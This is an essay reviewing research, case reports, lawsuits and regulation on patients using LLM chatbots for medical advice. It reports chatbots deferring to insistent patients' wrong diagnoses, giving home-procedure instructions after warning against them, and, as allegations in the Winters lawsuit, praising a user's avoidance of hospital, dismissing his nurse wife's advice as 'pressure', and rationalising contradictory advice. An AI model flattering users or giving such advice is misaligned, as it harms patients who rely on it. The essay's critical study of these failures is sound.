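In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help ordinary people work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Between August and October 2024, they gave each of 1,298 British adults one or two of ten invented cases, ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

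The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers.

When the models received the full case directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The group without a model, which used its usual sources, had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the group without a model. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

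The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users hadn't given them enough detail. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

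Second, people often left the relevant condition out of their answer even when the model had mentioned it. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people listed in their answers, 39% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Part of this second drop comes from the scoring, because an answer needed only one correct condition to count and people listed only 1.3 conditions on average. Someone who copied down every suggestion would have scored around 69%, but most of the conditions on their list would have been wrong.

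The trial found poor use of advice more than excessive obedience. It compared people with and without a model, but did not separately measure how often they followed right and wrong suggestions. A few comments suggest misplaced trust, such as one participant's explanation that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant, by contrast, held back information to test the model's suggestions against it.

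All three models are now old. Current ones may be better at asking for missing details, but higher test scores wouldn't establish this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, 61% of the answers named a relevant condition, and the simulated results for each case did not predict how real people had done on it. Someone needs to repeat the trial with current models and real users, including people with chronic illnesses. They know their usual symptoms far better than a volunteer reading about them, but might dismiss a new symptom as part of the old illness.

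### Can people spot a bad answer?

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot exchanges. These covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Ten gave accurate advice and five gave inaccurate advice. Eight used a confident tone and seven a tentative one. Seven of the 15 included a disclaimer.

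The accuracy of the advice mattered most. Averaged over the exchanges, 75% of participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and 23% agreed that the inaccurate advice was. They did worst on the exchange about a headache, in which the chatbot suggested that the cause was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water. Of the 115 participants, 41 (36%) thought this was accurate. A patient with migraine could easily get a similar answer when asking about a new symptom.

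The tone had little effect on how confident people thought the chatbot was. On average, they rated the tentative answers 5.0 out of 7 for confidence and the confident ones 4.9. The accurate answers scored 5.4 and the inaccurate ones 4.0, so people may have been responding to whether the advice seemed sensible. Tentative wording may even make bad advice easier to accept. Participants' willingness to follow the two tentative wrong answers averaged 3.7, compared with 2.6 for the three confident wrong ones. But five answers about different complaints are too few to separate the effect of tone from that of content, and one of the confident answers made the rather obvious mistake of calling heartburn "never dangerous".

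The study has other weaknesses. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, and the researchers didn't test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer. They also judged which answers were accurate without a clinician's review. Participants reported what they would do, but they might act differently when ill.

People seem to do worse when the errors are less obvious. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' answers to real questions from a telemedicine site with answers from GPT-3, which four physicians sorted into high and low accuracy. In one part of the study, 96 participants who didn't know the source called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers, and were about equally willing to follow either. "Low accuracy" included answers that most of the physicians rated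 only "maybe" accurate, so many were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. GPT-3 is also long outdated, but a newer model's rarer mistakes could be just as hard to notice.

People who depend more on AI may be less likely to notice errors in AI-written medical instructions. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised experiments, with 338 students and 563 online workers. Participants saw a patient's original discharge instructions next to an AI-written version, which was either faithful or contained several altered medical details. In both experiments, people who reported depending more on AI distinguished less between the faithful and altered versions.

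In the second experiment, the average participant trusted the faithful version only 0.2 points more than the altered one on a five-point scale. The difference disappeared for someone whose dependence score was about half a point above average. Putting the altered details in bold did not help. The online workers earned 50 cents each, so some may not have compared the texts carefully. The researchers also couldn't randomise people's habits, and those who already trust AI may use it more, so the result doesn't show that using an agent for a year makes a patient less critical.

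### When the patient suggests the answer

So far the advice has come from the model, but patients often put their own theory into the question. The man with migraine is more likely to ask "How long should I avoid wine?" than "What does my diary show?"

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), at Duke University and elsewhere, measured how common such leading questions are. For *What's Up, Doc?*, they collected 11,000 real health conversations, containing 25,000 user messages, from two public datasets of chatbot use. About 23% of the messages asking about treatment contained a leading question, such as "Will this drug work for my condition?" rather than "What would be the best drug for my condition?"

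Two clinicians then checked 75 of these questions. One judged that 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment and the other judged that 28 did, but they agreed on only 18 (24% of the 75). Together, these figures suggest that about one treatment question in 20 steers the chatbot towards a treatment that both clinicians would reject. This estimate is rough because a language model did most of the sorting and some users may have been students or researchers.

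In one worrying example from the Duke analysis, a parent asked a chatbot how to perform a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot correctly said that only professionals should do it, then gave instructions anyway. In Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*, Monica Agrawal, one of the researchers, explains that "people like models that agree with them", so chatbots may not push back. The analysis did not measure how often the chatbots agreed with users.

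*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that models do sometimes give way to an insistent patient. It tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases, asking for a ranked list of diagnoses in each. A simulated patient then insisted on a diagnosis over three more turns without adding any new symptoms. The models ranked the patient's wrong diagnosis first in 23% of conversations, and in 32% when it was a plausible alternative to the correct one.

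The two models behind free consumer chatbots did better. When the patient suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Sonnet 5 never agreed and Luna did so 2.8% of the time. But Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about plausible wrong diagnoses, mostly to something the patient hadn't suggested. Some of those changes may have corrected an initial mistake, but the patient had provided no new evidence, so the changes were usually a response to disagreement alone.

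A model is probably more likely to agree with a patient's belief about a trigger than with a wrong diagnosis, because there is rarely a textbook answer to contradict the belief. If the agent agrees that wine is to blame, the man may take this as independent confirmation of his own idea.

### Weeks of use, and what happens afterwards

Researchers can also measure reliance by taking the help away and seeing what people can still do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved their performance at first, but when the researchers removed it, performance dropped sharply and people gave up sooner.

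*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. How much they reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they asked. This suggests that an agent could do less damage if it left part of the reasoning to the patient, but the experiments were short and used only puzzles, and weaker solvers may have asked for more help.

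Longer studies of health advice are rare. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters including health. These self-reports can't show whether the advice was good.

The insulin calculator trial followed chronically ill people for months, but it measured how often they accepted doses, not how well they managed afterwards. Other evidence from diabetes consists of observations and concerns. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* reports that new users often watch the system closely for several weeks, and that some do extra finger-prick tests. In *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, one physician worried that users would lose the basic skills they need if the device fails.

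No published experiment appears to have given chronically ill people an LLM agent for weeks and then tested how they coped without it. Researchers could run one without giving patients bad advice about their own illness. They could show participants an invented patient's diary, ask which triggers it supports and when that patient should see a doctor, and then randomly give half of them an agent for three months. Afterwards, all participants would judge a new diary without the agent. If the agent group had fallen behind, its members would have lost some skill, which would matter most for decisions that patients must sometimes make without the agent, such as whether a headache is an emergency.

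### Warnings, shown uncertainty and a first guess

Disclaimers are the easiest remedy to add, but the evidence for them is weak. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across answers with a disclaimer, and about as widely across answers without one. The 89% was for an answer claiming that heartburn is never dangerous, so people may have been reacting to the bad advice rather than to the disclaimer below it.

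A more detailed warning can lower trust in AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 Americans to see the usual one-line disclaimer or first read a series of cards about the risks. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards specifically about health lowered trust further, while explaining how language models produce errors made no clear difference. The cards had a larger effect on people who knew less about AI, who otherwise tended to trust it more.

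But lower trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. People who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on AI, and the experiment didn't test whether they could tell good answers from bad ones. If a warning makes patients equally suspicious of all advice, they may ignore correct advice to see a doctor as well as wrong advice about wine.

Showing how uncertain each answer is should help more, because the warning can vary with the answer. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which displaying uncertainty reduced over-reliance. This only works if the model reports less confidence when it is wrong, and the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test rated their confidence as high for every emergency they missed. Words like "probably" may not be enough either, given how people rated the tentative answers. For a suspected trigger, the agent could show the evidence, such as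 "two headaches after wine, and no record of the evenings without one".

Citations can also give people false confidence in an answer. When physicians judged that a citation supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77% of the time, compared with 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, compared with 92%). The physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already liked the answer. Even so, if doctors who check sources still accept wrong answers, telling patients to check sources is unlikely to protect them.

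A third remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested three versions of this on a task where people decide whether two photographs show the same person. None significantly improved overall performance. People who chose to ask for the AI's advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who didn't ask did better when the AI would have been wrong and worse when it would have been right. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which making people stop and think reduced over-reliance, though the benefit varied with the task and the person.

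Asking for the patient's view first has an extra risk with a health agent, because the agent's explanation may simply repeat that view. The man could instead write down his guess where the agent can't see it, read the agent's explanation, and then compare the two. This would keep him in the habit of reading his own diary, and any agreement would be somewhat better evidence than if the agent had seen his guess. Nobody seems to have tested this with patients.

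## Field trials, patient diaries and case reports

Researchers have tested self-management agents on patients since at least 2010, but rarely the kind most patients use now. The older trials mostly tested small programs that followed fixed rules, and the newer trials seldom last more than a few weeks. The evidence on people who take advice from a general-purpose LLM over months comes mainly from diaries, case reports and allegations in court.

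### Reviews that did not count harms

Altom, Taha and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Chronic Disease Management*, found only ten studies, all published between 2010 and 2020. Two were randomised trials of chatbots for anxiety and depression, with 74 and 70 people. Most of the other agents were prototypes. In a study of people with chronic lung disease, the speech recognition worked so badly that a human operator had to stand in for it.

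A second review, *Conversational Agents Supporting Self-Management in People With a Chronic Disease* (Peerbolte, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025), covers 25 studies published between January 2018 and April 2024. The studies tested 23 agents, most often for diabetes or cancer. Ten of the agents followed hand-written rules, and only four relied entirely on AI to understand patients or reply to them. Fifteen came with other help, such as a monitoring device or a nurse who answered questions the agent couldn't, so any improvement in those patients may be partly due to that help.

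*Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the review closest to today's products. It covers 38 studies, published up to November 2025, of LLM agents for diabetes, heart disease, obesity and related conditions. Half were technical evaluations, for example of simulated conversations. The other half involved people, but some of those people were clinicians or other experts who rated the agent's answers. Few studies measured behaviour or physical health, and those that did were usually pilots, short studies or single cases.

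None of the three reviews was designed to count harms. Altom and colleagues collected data on engagement, adherence, symptoms and health outcomes. Peerbolte and colleagues sorted outcomes into clinical results, feasibility and acceptability. Zhao and colleagues checked whether each study described its safety mechanisms. Of the 38 studies, 16 described them fully, but a description doesn't show that a safeguard worked. Individual studies may have recorded harms, but these reviews provide no total.

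The studies were also too small to reveal rare harms. The nine studies in Altom and colleagues' review that gave a sample size had 348 participants in total. If an agent seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a group of that size would have only a 29% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 users, and someone would still have to recognise that the advice had caused the harm.

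### A smart speaker that adjusts insulin

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject long-acting insulin once a day, and the right dose depends on their blood sugar before breakfast. Doctors typically adjust the dose at visits three to six months apart, so patients can spend years on too little. In an early trial reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) let software change patients' doses through a two-minute daily conversation with an Amazon smart speaker.

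The AI handled only the conversation. Before the speaker gave any advice, the patient's clinician chose a starting dose, a target blood sugar range and the rules for changing the dose. Each day the patient reported a blood sugar reading and recent insulin use, and the program applied those rules and stated the next dose. The same inputs always produced the same answer. Separate emergency rules covered very low and very high readings, and clinicians could follow the data online.

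Researchers randomly assigned 32 adults to a smart speaker or to usual care for eight weeks. The usual-care group also got a smart speaker, but it only reminded them to fill in an online log.

| | Voice agent (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| At the blood sugar target after eight weeks | 13 | 4 |
| Median time to reach the target | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average change in fasting blood sugar | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
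| Recorded insulin adherence | 83% | 50% |
| Dose changes per person | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of non-severe low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |
| Episodes of severe low blood sugar | 0 | 0 |

The improvement in blood sugar is large for such a small trial. Nayak and colleagues attribute it mainly to frequent dose changes and to patients following the protocol. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes professional 1.3 times on average, but only one group had its dose adjusted between visits. A nurse who phoned twice a week and applied the same rules might have done as well, though at much greater cost.

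The adherence figures are less reliable because they come from the patients' own logs. Someone in usual care who injected insulin but forgot to record it would have looked non-adherent. Patients could also have forgotten to log episodes of low blood sugar, so the similar counts of 11 and 10 don't prove that the two approaches were equally safe.

The absence of severe episodes is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety. Even if the agent caused a severe episode in one in ten patients over eight weeks, a group of 16 patients would have none about 19% of the time.

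The agent's narrow job also left little room for the errors people worry about with LLMs. It didn't try to explain a high reading, so it couldn't save a false explanation to memory. Patients logged data on 50 of the 56 days, so the agent got a new reading almost every day, and a dose that no longer suited the patient would usually show up quickly. The clinician's protocol could still become outdated, and clinicians changed it once for four of the 16 patients, for instance to alter the target or the maximum dose. The man with migraine has no equivalent of the morning blood sugar reading, and nobody has set limits on what his agent may suggest.

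### Later insulin trials

By October 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* had reviewed seven randomised trials of AI in insulin dosing, published between 2020 and 2025. It reports no increase in severe low blood sugar, diabetic ketoacidosis or other serious adverse events, but notes as a limitation that the trials were small and short.

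A five-day trial in Chinese hospitals tested software that recommended insulin doses for adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. Patients' blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with senior specialists, which was enough to show that the software was not meaningfully worse.

Doctors adopted 98.9% of the software's recommendations, while patients using the adaptive insulin calculator were much more selective. The doctors' trust seems mostly justified, given how well their patients did. But doctors who accept nearly every recommendation may eventually stop checking them, and a five-day trial is too short to show whether this happens.

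Another trial tested a small neural network that controlled insulin delivery automatically. Six adults with type 1 diabetes used it for one week and their usual systems for another. Their average blood sugar was slightly lower with the network (161 mg/dL, compared with 168), but the researchers designed the study to check safety and feasibility and did no statistical tests.

None of the seven trials appears to have let a general-purpose LLM choose the dose. Their good safety record comes from specialised systems with a measured target, so it provides little evidence about the safety of dosing advice from a general chatbot.

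### Four weeks of diaries in China

In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to use whichever LLMs they liked and keep a diary for four weeks, then interviewed them. The insulin trials, by contrast, gave patients a system and told them how to use it. Some participants in the diary study had long-term conditions such as diabetes, migraine or chronic knee pain, while others had a broken leg or a perforated eardrum. Most used general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

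Patients submitted 587 entries about consultations. In 478 of them (81%) the patient had consulted only a model, in 80 both a model and a clinician, and in 29 only a clinician. These figures probably overstate how often patients ordinarily consult models, because the researchers paid $1.50 for each entry that described a consultation and nothing for a day without one, and asking a model is much easier than seeing a clinician.

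Between visits, patients used the models mostly for everyday decisions. All but one asked about diet and daily habits, and 14 asked which hospital or department to go to. A woman with kidney stones used a model to turn her doctor's general advice into specific daily tasks. This is a sensible use, but the model has to fill in details the doctor never gave. Cao and colleagues point out that patients have little ability to judge whether those details are right.

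The models also influenced decisions about when to seek care. One woman asked two of them about her inflamed ear. Both recommended an examination, and she went to hospital straight away. A model told another woman, who had an ovarian cyst caused by endometriosis, that harmless changes last a day or two, while abnormal ones last more than three days and come with abdominal pain. She decided hers were harmless. When she felt dizzy on another day, a model suggested low blood pressure as a possible cause and explained when to get help, which reassured her.

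Cao and colleagues worry about "misplaced calm", in which a gentle, well-organised answer delays necessary care. They can't tell how often this happened, or whether the woman with the cyst relied too much on what she read, because they didn't analyse the conversations word for word or grade the advice. Their policy was also not to correct anything the models told participants.

Patients did check some of the advice. Several compared models with one another, and others asked a model about a doctor's advice. They trusted the doctor more when the answers matched, and when they didn't, they weighed the two and sometimes challenged the doctor. For example, a woman with vaginitis read in an LLM's answer that one seven-day round of a treatment was enough and that more could damage the tissue. She decided to stop after one round and, sensibly, raised this at a follow-up visit, where her doctor agreed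 it was a reasonable option.

Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check because the two models have probably learned from many of the same texts. They also get the same description from the patient, so both will miss any symptom she leaves out.

A doctor's opinion isn't fully independent either if the model has shaped what the patient reports. Eighteen of the 25 participants said that models helped them describe their symptoms. The woman with the ear problem read about the typical signs of a middle-ear infection, suspected that she had one and told her doctor about a popping sound. The doctor examined her again and confirmed the infection. But someone who has learned the typical signs of the wrong disease might emphasise those and forget their other symptoms. A doctor can check an ear by looking at it, but often has little to examine when a patient reports a headache.

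Reliance seems to have grown for some patients. The woman with kidney stones had hardly used LLMs before the study and at first saw the model as a machine that recited rules. By her 25th entry it felt like "an old friend who understands my troubles". Others had reasons to be wary. On day three, a patient with knee pain complained that the model couldn't remember the previous day's question and often contradicted its own advice. These are individual accounts, and the researchers didn't measure reliance at the start and the end, so it isn't clear whether patients in general checked the model's advice less by the fourth week.

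Cao and colleagues also report that participants who knew less about AI were more likely to trust it too much. Even the least knowledgeable scored 4.8 out of 7 on a questionnaire about AI, so the problem could be worse among people with little experience. The average participant was only 25 years old. Of the 42 people who began the study, seven dropped out and the researchers excluded ten whose entries were too short or irrelevant. The remaining sample may therefore leave out people who found the chatbots useless.

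The diary study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether patients would have sought care earlier or later without an LLM. The answer may also depend on the country. In China, hospital appointments are often very short and family doctors are scarce, so patients have more reason to ask a chatbot and fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

### Three months of bromide

Illingworth retells the best-known medical case in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. A 60-year-old man had read that table salt was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself, eating sodium bromide instead of salt for three months.

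He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors held him under a psychiatric order. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range (7.3 mg). He spent three weeks in hospital.

The blood test leaves little doubt that bromide made him ill. ChatGPT's part is less certain, because the doctors who published the case couldn't see the original chat. Bromide could have been a reasonable answer to a chemistry question if he asked what can replace chloride without mentioning food, but it was dangerous advice if he asked what to put on his dinner. In October 2026, Illingworth put the question to four chatbots and none repeated the mistake, but this is only a rough test of whether the problem has gone away, because the man's exact words are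 lost.

The man who used sodium bromide instead of salt for three months wasn't managing a chronic illness, but his case is relevant to people who are. A single chatbot reply led to a daily habit, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone checked on him. An agent with a memory could have asked a week later how the new diet was going and what he was using instead of salt. But it could also have saved "uses sodium bromide" as a preference and planned meals around it. Bromide poisoning affects the mind, so the longer he continued, the less able he was to notice that something was wrong.

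### The Winters lawsuit

The bromide case has good medical evidence but no chat transcript. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. His lawsuit quotes the chat at length but gives only his side of the medical story. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

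Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out allegations that a court would still have to test. Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 doctors diagnosed him with an overgrowth of gut bacteria and chronic prostatitis, a painful inflammation of the prostate. That June he began using ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, at first mostly to ask about geography, politics and the Bible.

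The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice to Winters became more specific as its warnings disappeared. In October 2024, when he asked about a numb thigh, it told him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025, it was specifying morning, midday and evening doses of supplements for him. His lawyers' graph shows fewer disclaimers as his use increased. That would fit their claim that long use weakened the safeguards, but Winters was also asking more personal questions by then, and OpenAI updated the model several times, so the graph doesn't establish what caused the decline.

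In June 2025, Winters had a dizzy spell at home and then a worse one while preaching. Emergency staff examined him at the church and said he appeared stable. According to the complaint, ChatGPT then attributed his dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It allegedly approved of his staying in a recliner and told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". When he said people at church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his decision brave.

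On July 13, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. Hours earlier, he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin. It allegedly replied that this was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic trouble. According to the complaint, the tenderness was the start of the embolism.

If these quotations are accurate and fairly chosen, the case contains all three kinds of failure. ChatGPT inferred a diagnosis from symptoms and home blood pressure readings, and one hospital doctor later wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)." ChatGPT also attributed a new and dangerous symptom to an old condition. Winters followed the advice for weeks, even though people around him urged him to see a doctor.

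ChatGPT also allegedly explained away a contradiction in its advice to Winters. It first discouraged medication, then recommended specific drugs. When Winters pointed this out, it replied that his nervous system had needed to settle without drugs first and was now ready for them. A patient could easily mistake this for careful medical reasoning, but the explanation is no evidence for either piece of advice if the agent can justify both equally well.

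The medical cause is less clear than the opening of the complaint suggests. His doctors thought the embolism had developed because he moved so little, which would support the claim that the advice to rest harmed him. But they also said smaller clots might have caused the earlier symptoms that looked like dysautonomia. If so, he may already have had clots when the dizziness began, before ChatGPT encouraged him to stay in the recliner. It is also possible that the first clots made him dizzy and the weeks of rest then produced the larger ones. In that case, the worst mistake was not sending him for tests in June, and the emergency staff who saw him at the church had also missed the problem.

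The chat log can show what ChatGPT told him, but not what he would have done without it. He had already lost confidence in doctors, so he might have stayed at home anyway, or he might have gone to hospital after the second dizzy spell. A court can form a view on that in his case, but its finding wouldn't show how often this happens to others or whether newer models would do the same.

### Patients who changed or stopped treatment

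The most direct danger for a chronic patient is giving up a treatment that works. According to Tech Justice Law's complaint, ChatGPT encouraged something similar the day after the embolism, when it supported a plan for Winters to recover at home instead of in the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. When he said that his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go, it allegedly described her advice as "pressure" that might not be safe for him.

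The Futurism article *Reality Break* covers another lawsuit over GPT-4o, brought by a man named Jacquez, who says OpenAI used his data to draw him in and make him more delusional. The article says his story fits a pattern in Futurism's earlier reporting, in which people who have managed a mental illness for years have a breakdown during heavy chatbot use, often going off medication and rejecting medical care.

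When a chatbot user stops taking a drug and the illness returns, it can be hard to tell which happened first. The chatbot might have persuaded the person to stop, causing the illness to return. Or the illness might have begun to return first, with long nights of chatting and a belief that the drug is unnecessary as early signs. Chocolate and migraine pose the same problem, because a craving for chocolate may be an early symptom of an attack rather than its cause. Dated chats and pharmacy records could help, since they might show whether the person missed a refill before or after the chatbot first discussed stopping.

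Both explanations could apply to the same person. A patient who stops a drug because of a relapse may still be more likely to restart it if the agent asks about missed doses and urges them to call the clinic than if it agrees that the drug was never needed.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

A few cases can prove that a kind of harm is possible, but not that it is common. If one in a million of ChatGPT's roughly 300 million weekly health users suffered serious harm over a year, there would be about 300 victims, and most would never be the subject of a journal article or a court case. The known cases are compatible with that rate and with much lower or higher ones.

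The cases that become public are also unusual. Doctors published the bromide case partly because hardly anyone eats bromide now. If someone with asthma waits two days too long to seek care because a chatbot said the attack could wait, doctors see an ordinary asthma attack and may never ask about the chatbot. The most common harms could therefore be the hardest to notice. The benefits are just as easy to miss, because doctors rarely write case reports about patients who had an ear examined in time.

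Hospitals could help establish whether chatbots delay care by asking every patient who arrives with a severe asthma attack or ketoacidosis whether they consulted a chatbot first. Researchers could then compare patients who waited too long with similar patients who came in promptly. More chatbot use among the late arrivals would suggest that chatbots contribute to delays but wouldn't prove it, because people who avoid doctors may also be more likely to ask a chatbot. Researchers would also need to read the chats, with the patients' permission, to see whether the chatbot advised waiting or the patient ignored advice to go to the hospital.

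## Regulation and supervised use

US law requires the maker of a medical device to tell the regulator when the device may have killed or seriously injured someone, so officials can learn of harms without waiting for a lawsuit or a journal article. But this duty covers a self-management agent only if the agent counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker intends it to do.

### Wellness product or medical device

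In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. *General Wellness* (2026) isn't legally binding, but it defines a wellness product as one that is low-risk and that its maker intends only for general wellness.

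A product fails the second test if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or relies on an intervention or technology that could be dangerous without specific controls. The examples of products that fail are all physical, such as sunlamps, lasers and implants. An agent that only gives advice could easily pass, although bad advice can also injure people.

Wellness products can refer to some chronic diseases. One of the FDA's examples is software that coaches breathing and relaxation, which "may help living well with migraine headaches". The link between the habit and the disease has to be generally accepted.

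Products that measure the body, such as a watch that estimates blood pressure, face tighter limits. They can show trends and relate them to sleep or stress, but they can't guide treatment or help choose a drug dose. The guidance also rules out references to specific diseases, but the FDA probably meant this rule only for sensors, because it follows a passage on them and would otherwise exclude the guidance's own migraine example. A law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), warns that the new policy has a few ambiguities.

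The policy also restricts warnings. A wellness product may suggest seeing a professional when a reading is outside its usual range, but only if it doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A company that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to keep its warnings vague. For someone with asthma whose oxygen is falling, "an evaluation may be helpful" is much worse advice than "go to the emergency room now".

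The FDA doesn't intend to check whether low-risk wellness products meet the rules for devices, including the duty to report harms. It adds that a product covered by this policy hasn't necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

### The same advice in the US, the EU and the UK

The table lists three pieces of advice that the man with migraine might get from his agent. For each, it shows the likely result if the maker sells the agent for the purpose that the advice implies.

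| Advice | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Regular sleep may help you live well with migraine" | Wellness product | Usually not a device | Usually not a device |
| "Stop eating cheese, because it triggers your migraines" | Probably a device | Probably a device, class IIa | Probably a device |
| "Raise your propranolol to 80 mg" | Device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device |

The advice about cheese goes beyond wellness because it names a cause of this patient's disease and tells him how to manage it. Under a separate policy on medical apps, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that helps people with asthma track attacks and environmental triggers. An agent could therefore keep a diary of what the patient eats without being regulated, but become subject to regulation as soon as it draws a conclusion from the entries.

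US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device, but only if a health professional uses it and can review the basis for its recommendations. Software that helps a patient decide alone whether to double a dose falls outside this exemption. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, warns that the FDA is more likely to treat decision-support software as a device if professionals can't see how it works.

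The EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise does not cover software for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An agent that adjusts insulin would probably be in class IIb or III. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, so these classes may change. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also requires logging and human oversight for AI devices that need an outside assessment.

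Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002. Software with a medical purpose counts as a device, but much of it falls into the lowest class, where makers declare their own compliance. The regulator, the MHRA, plans to move riskier software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

In all three places, the difficult case is a general chatbot whose advice goes beyond its stated purpose. OpenAI states that ChatGPT's health feature isn't for diagnosis or treatment, but the man can still ask it about propranolol, and people ask general chatbots such questions every day. The FDA considers a product's functions as well as its label, so a disclaimer may not be enough to exempt a chatbot from regulation.

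In 2024, the sensor maker Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said this needed no submission to the FDA before launch, according to MedTech Dive. Dexcom's newer Glucose Health Program also draws AI insights from glucose data, but the FDA treats it as a device because Dexcom intends it to help screen for diabetes.

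### A proposed scale of risk

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA releases highly anticipated discussion paper* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper outlines two scales for judging risk, which are how strongly the software directs the user or acts by itself, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A remark that some people blame cheese for migraines would score low on both scales, while an instruction to raise a dose would score high on both. An agent that changed the prescription itself would score even higher on the first scale.

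This would improve on the wellness test because it accounts for the harm bad advice can do. But a scale that rates one output at a time could miss harm that accumulates, such as when a patient gives up 20 foods over two years, each a small change by itself.

Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that software for patients may need stricter controls, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake. The FDA also raises the idea of testing the finished product as people would use it, instead of the underlying model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. For a self-management agent, the finished product includes its memory, so a test that begins every case with an empty record would not show how the memory carries mistakes forward.

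None of this is a rule yet. The paper contains 26 questions, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that the paper's ideas for monitoring products after sale may need new legal powers. Public comments were due October 19.

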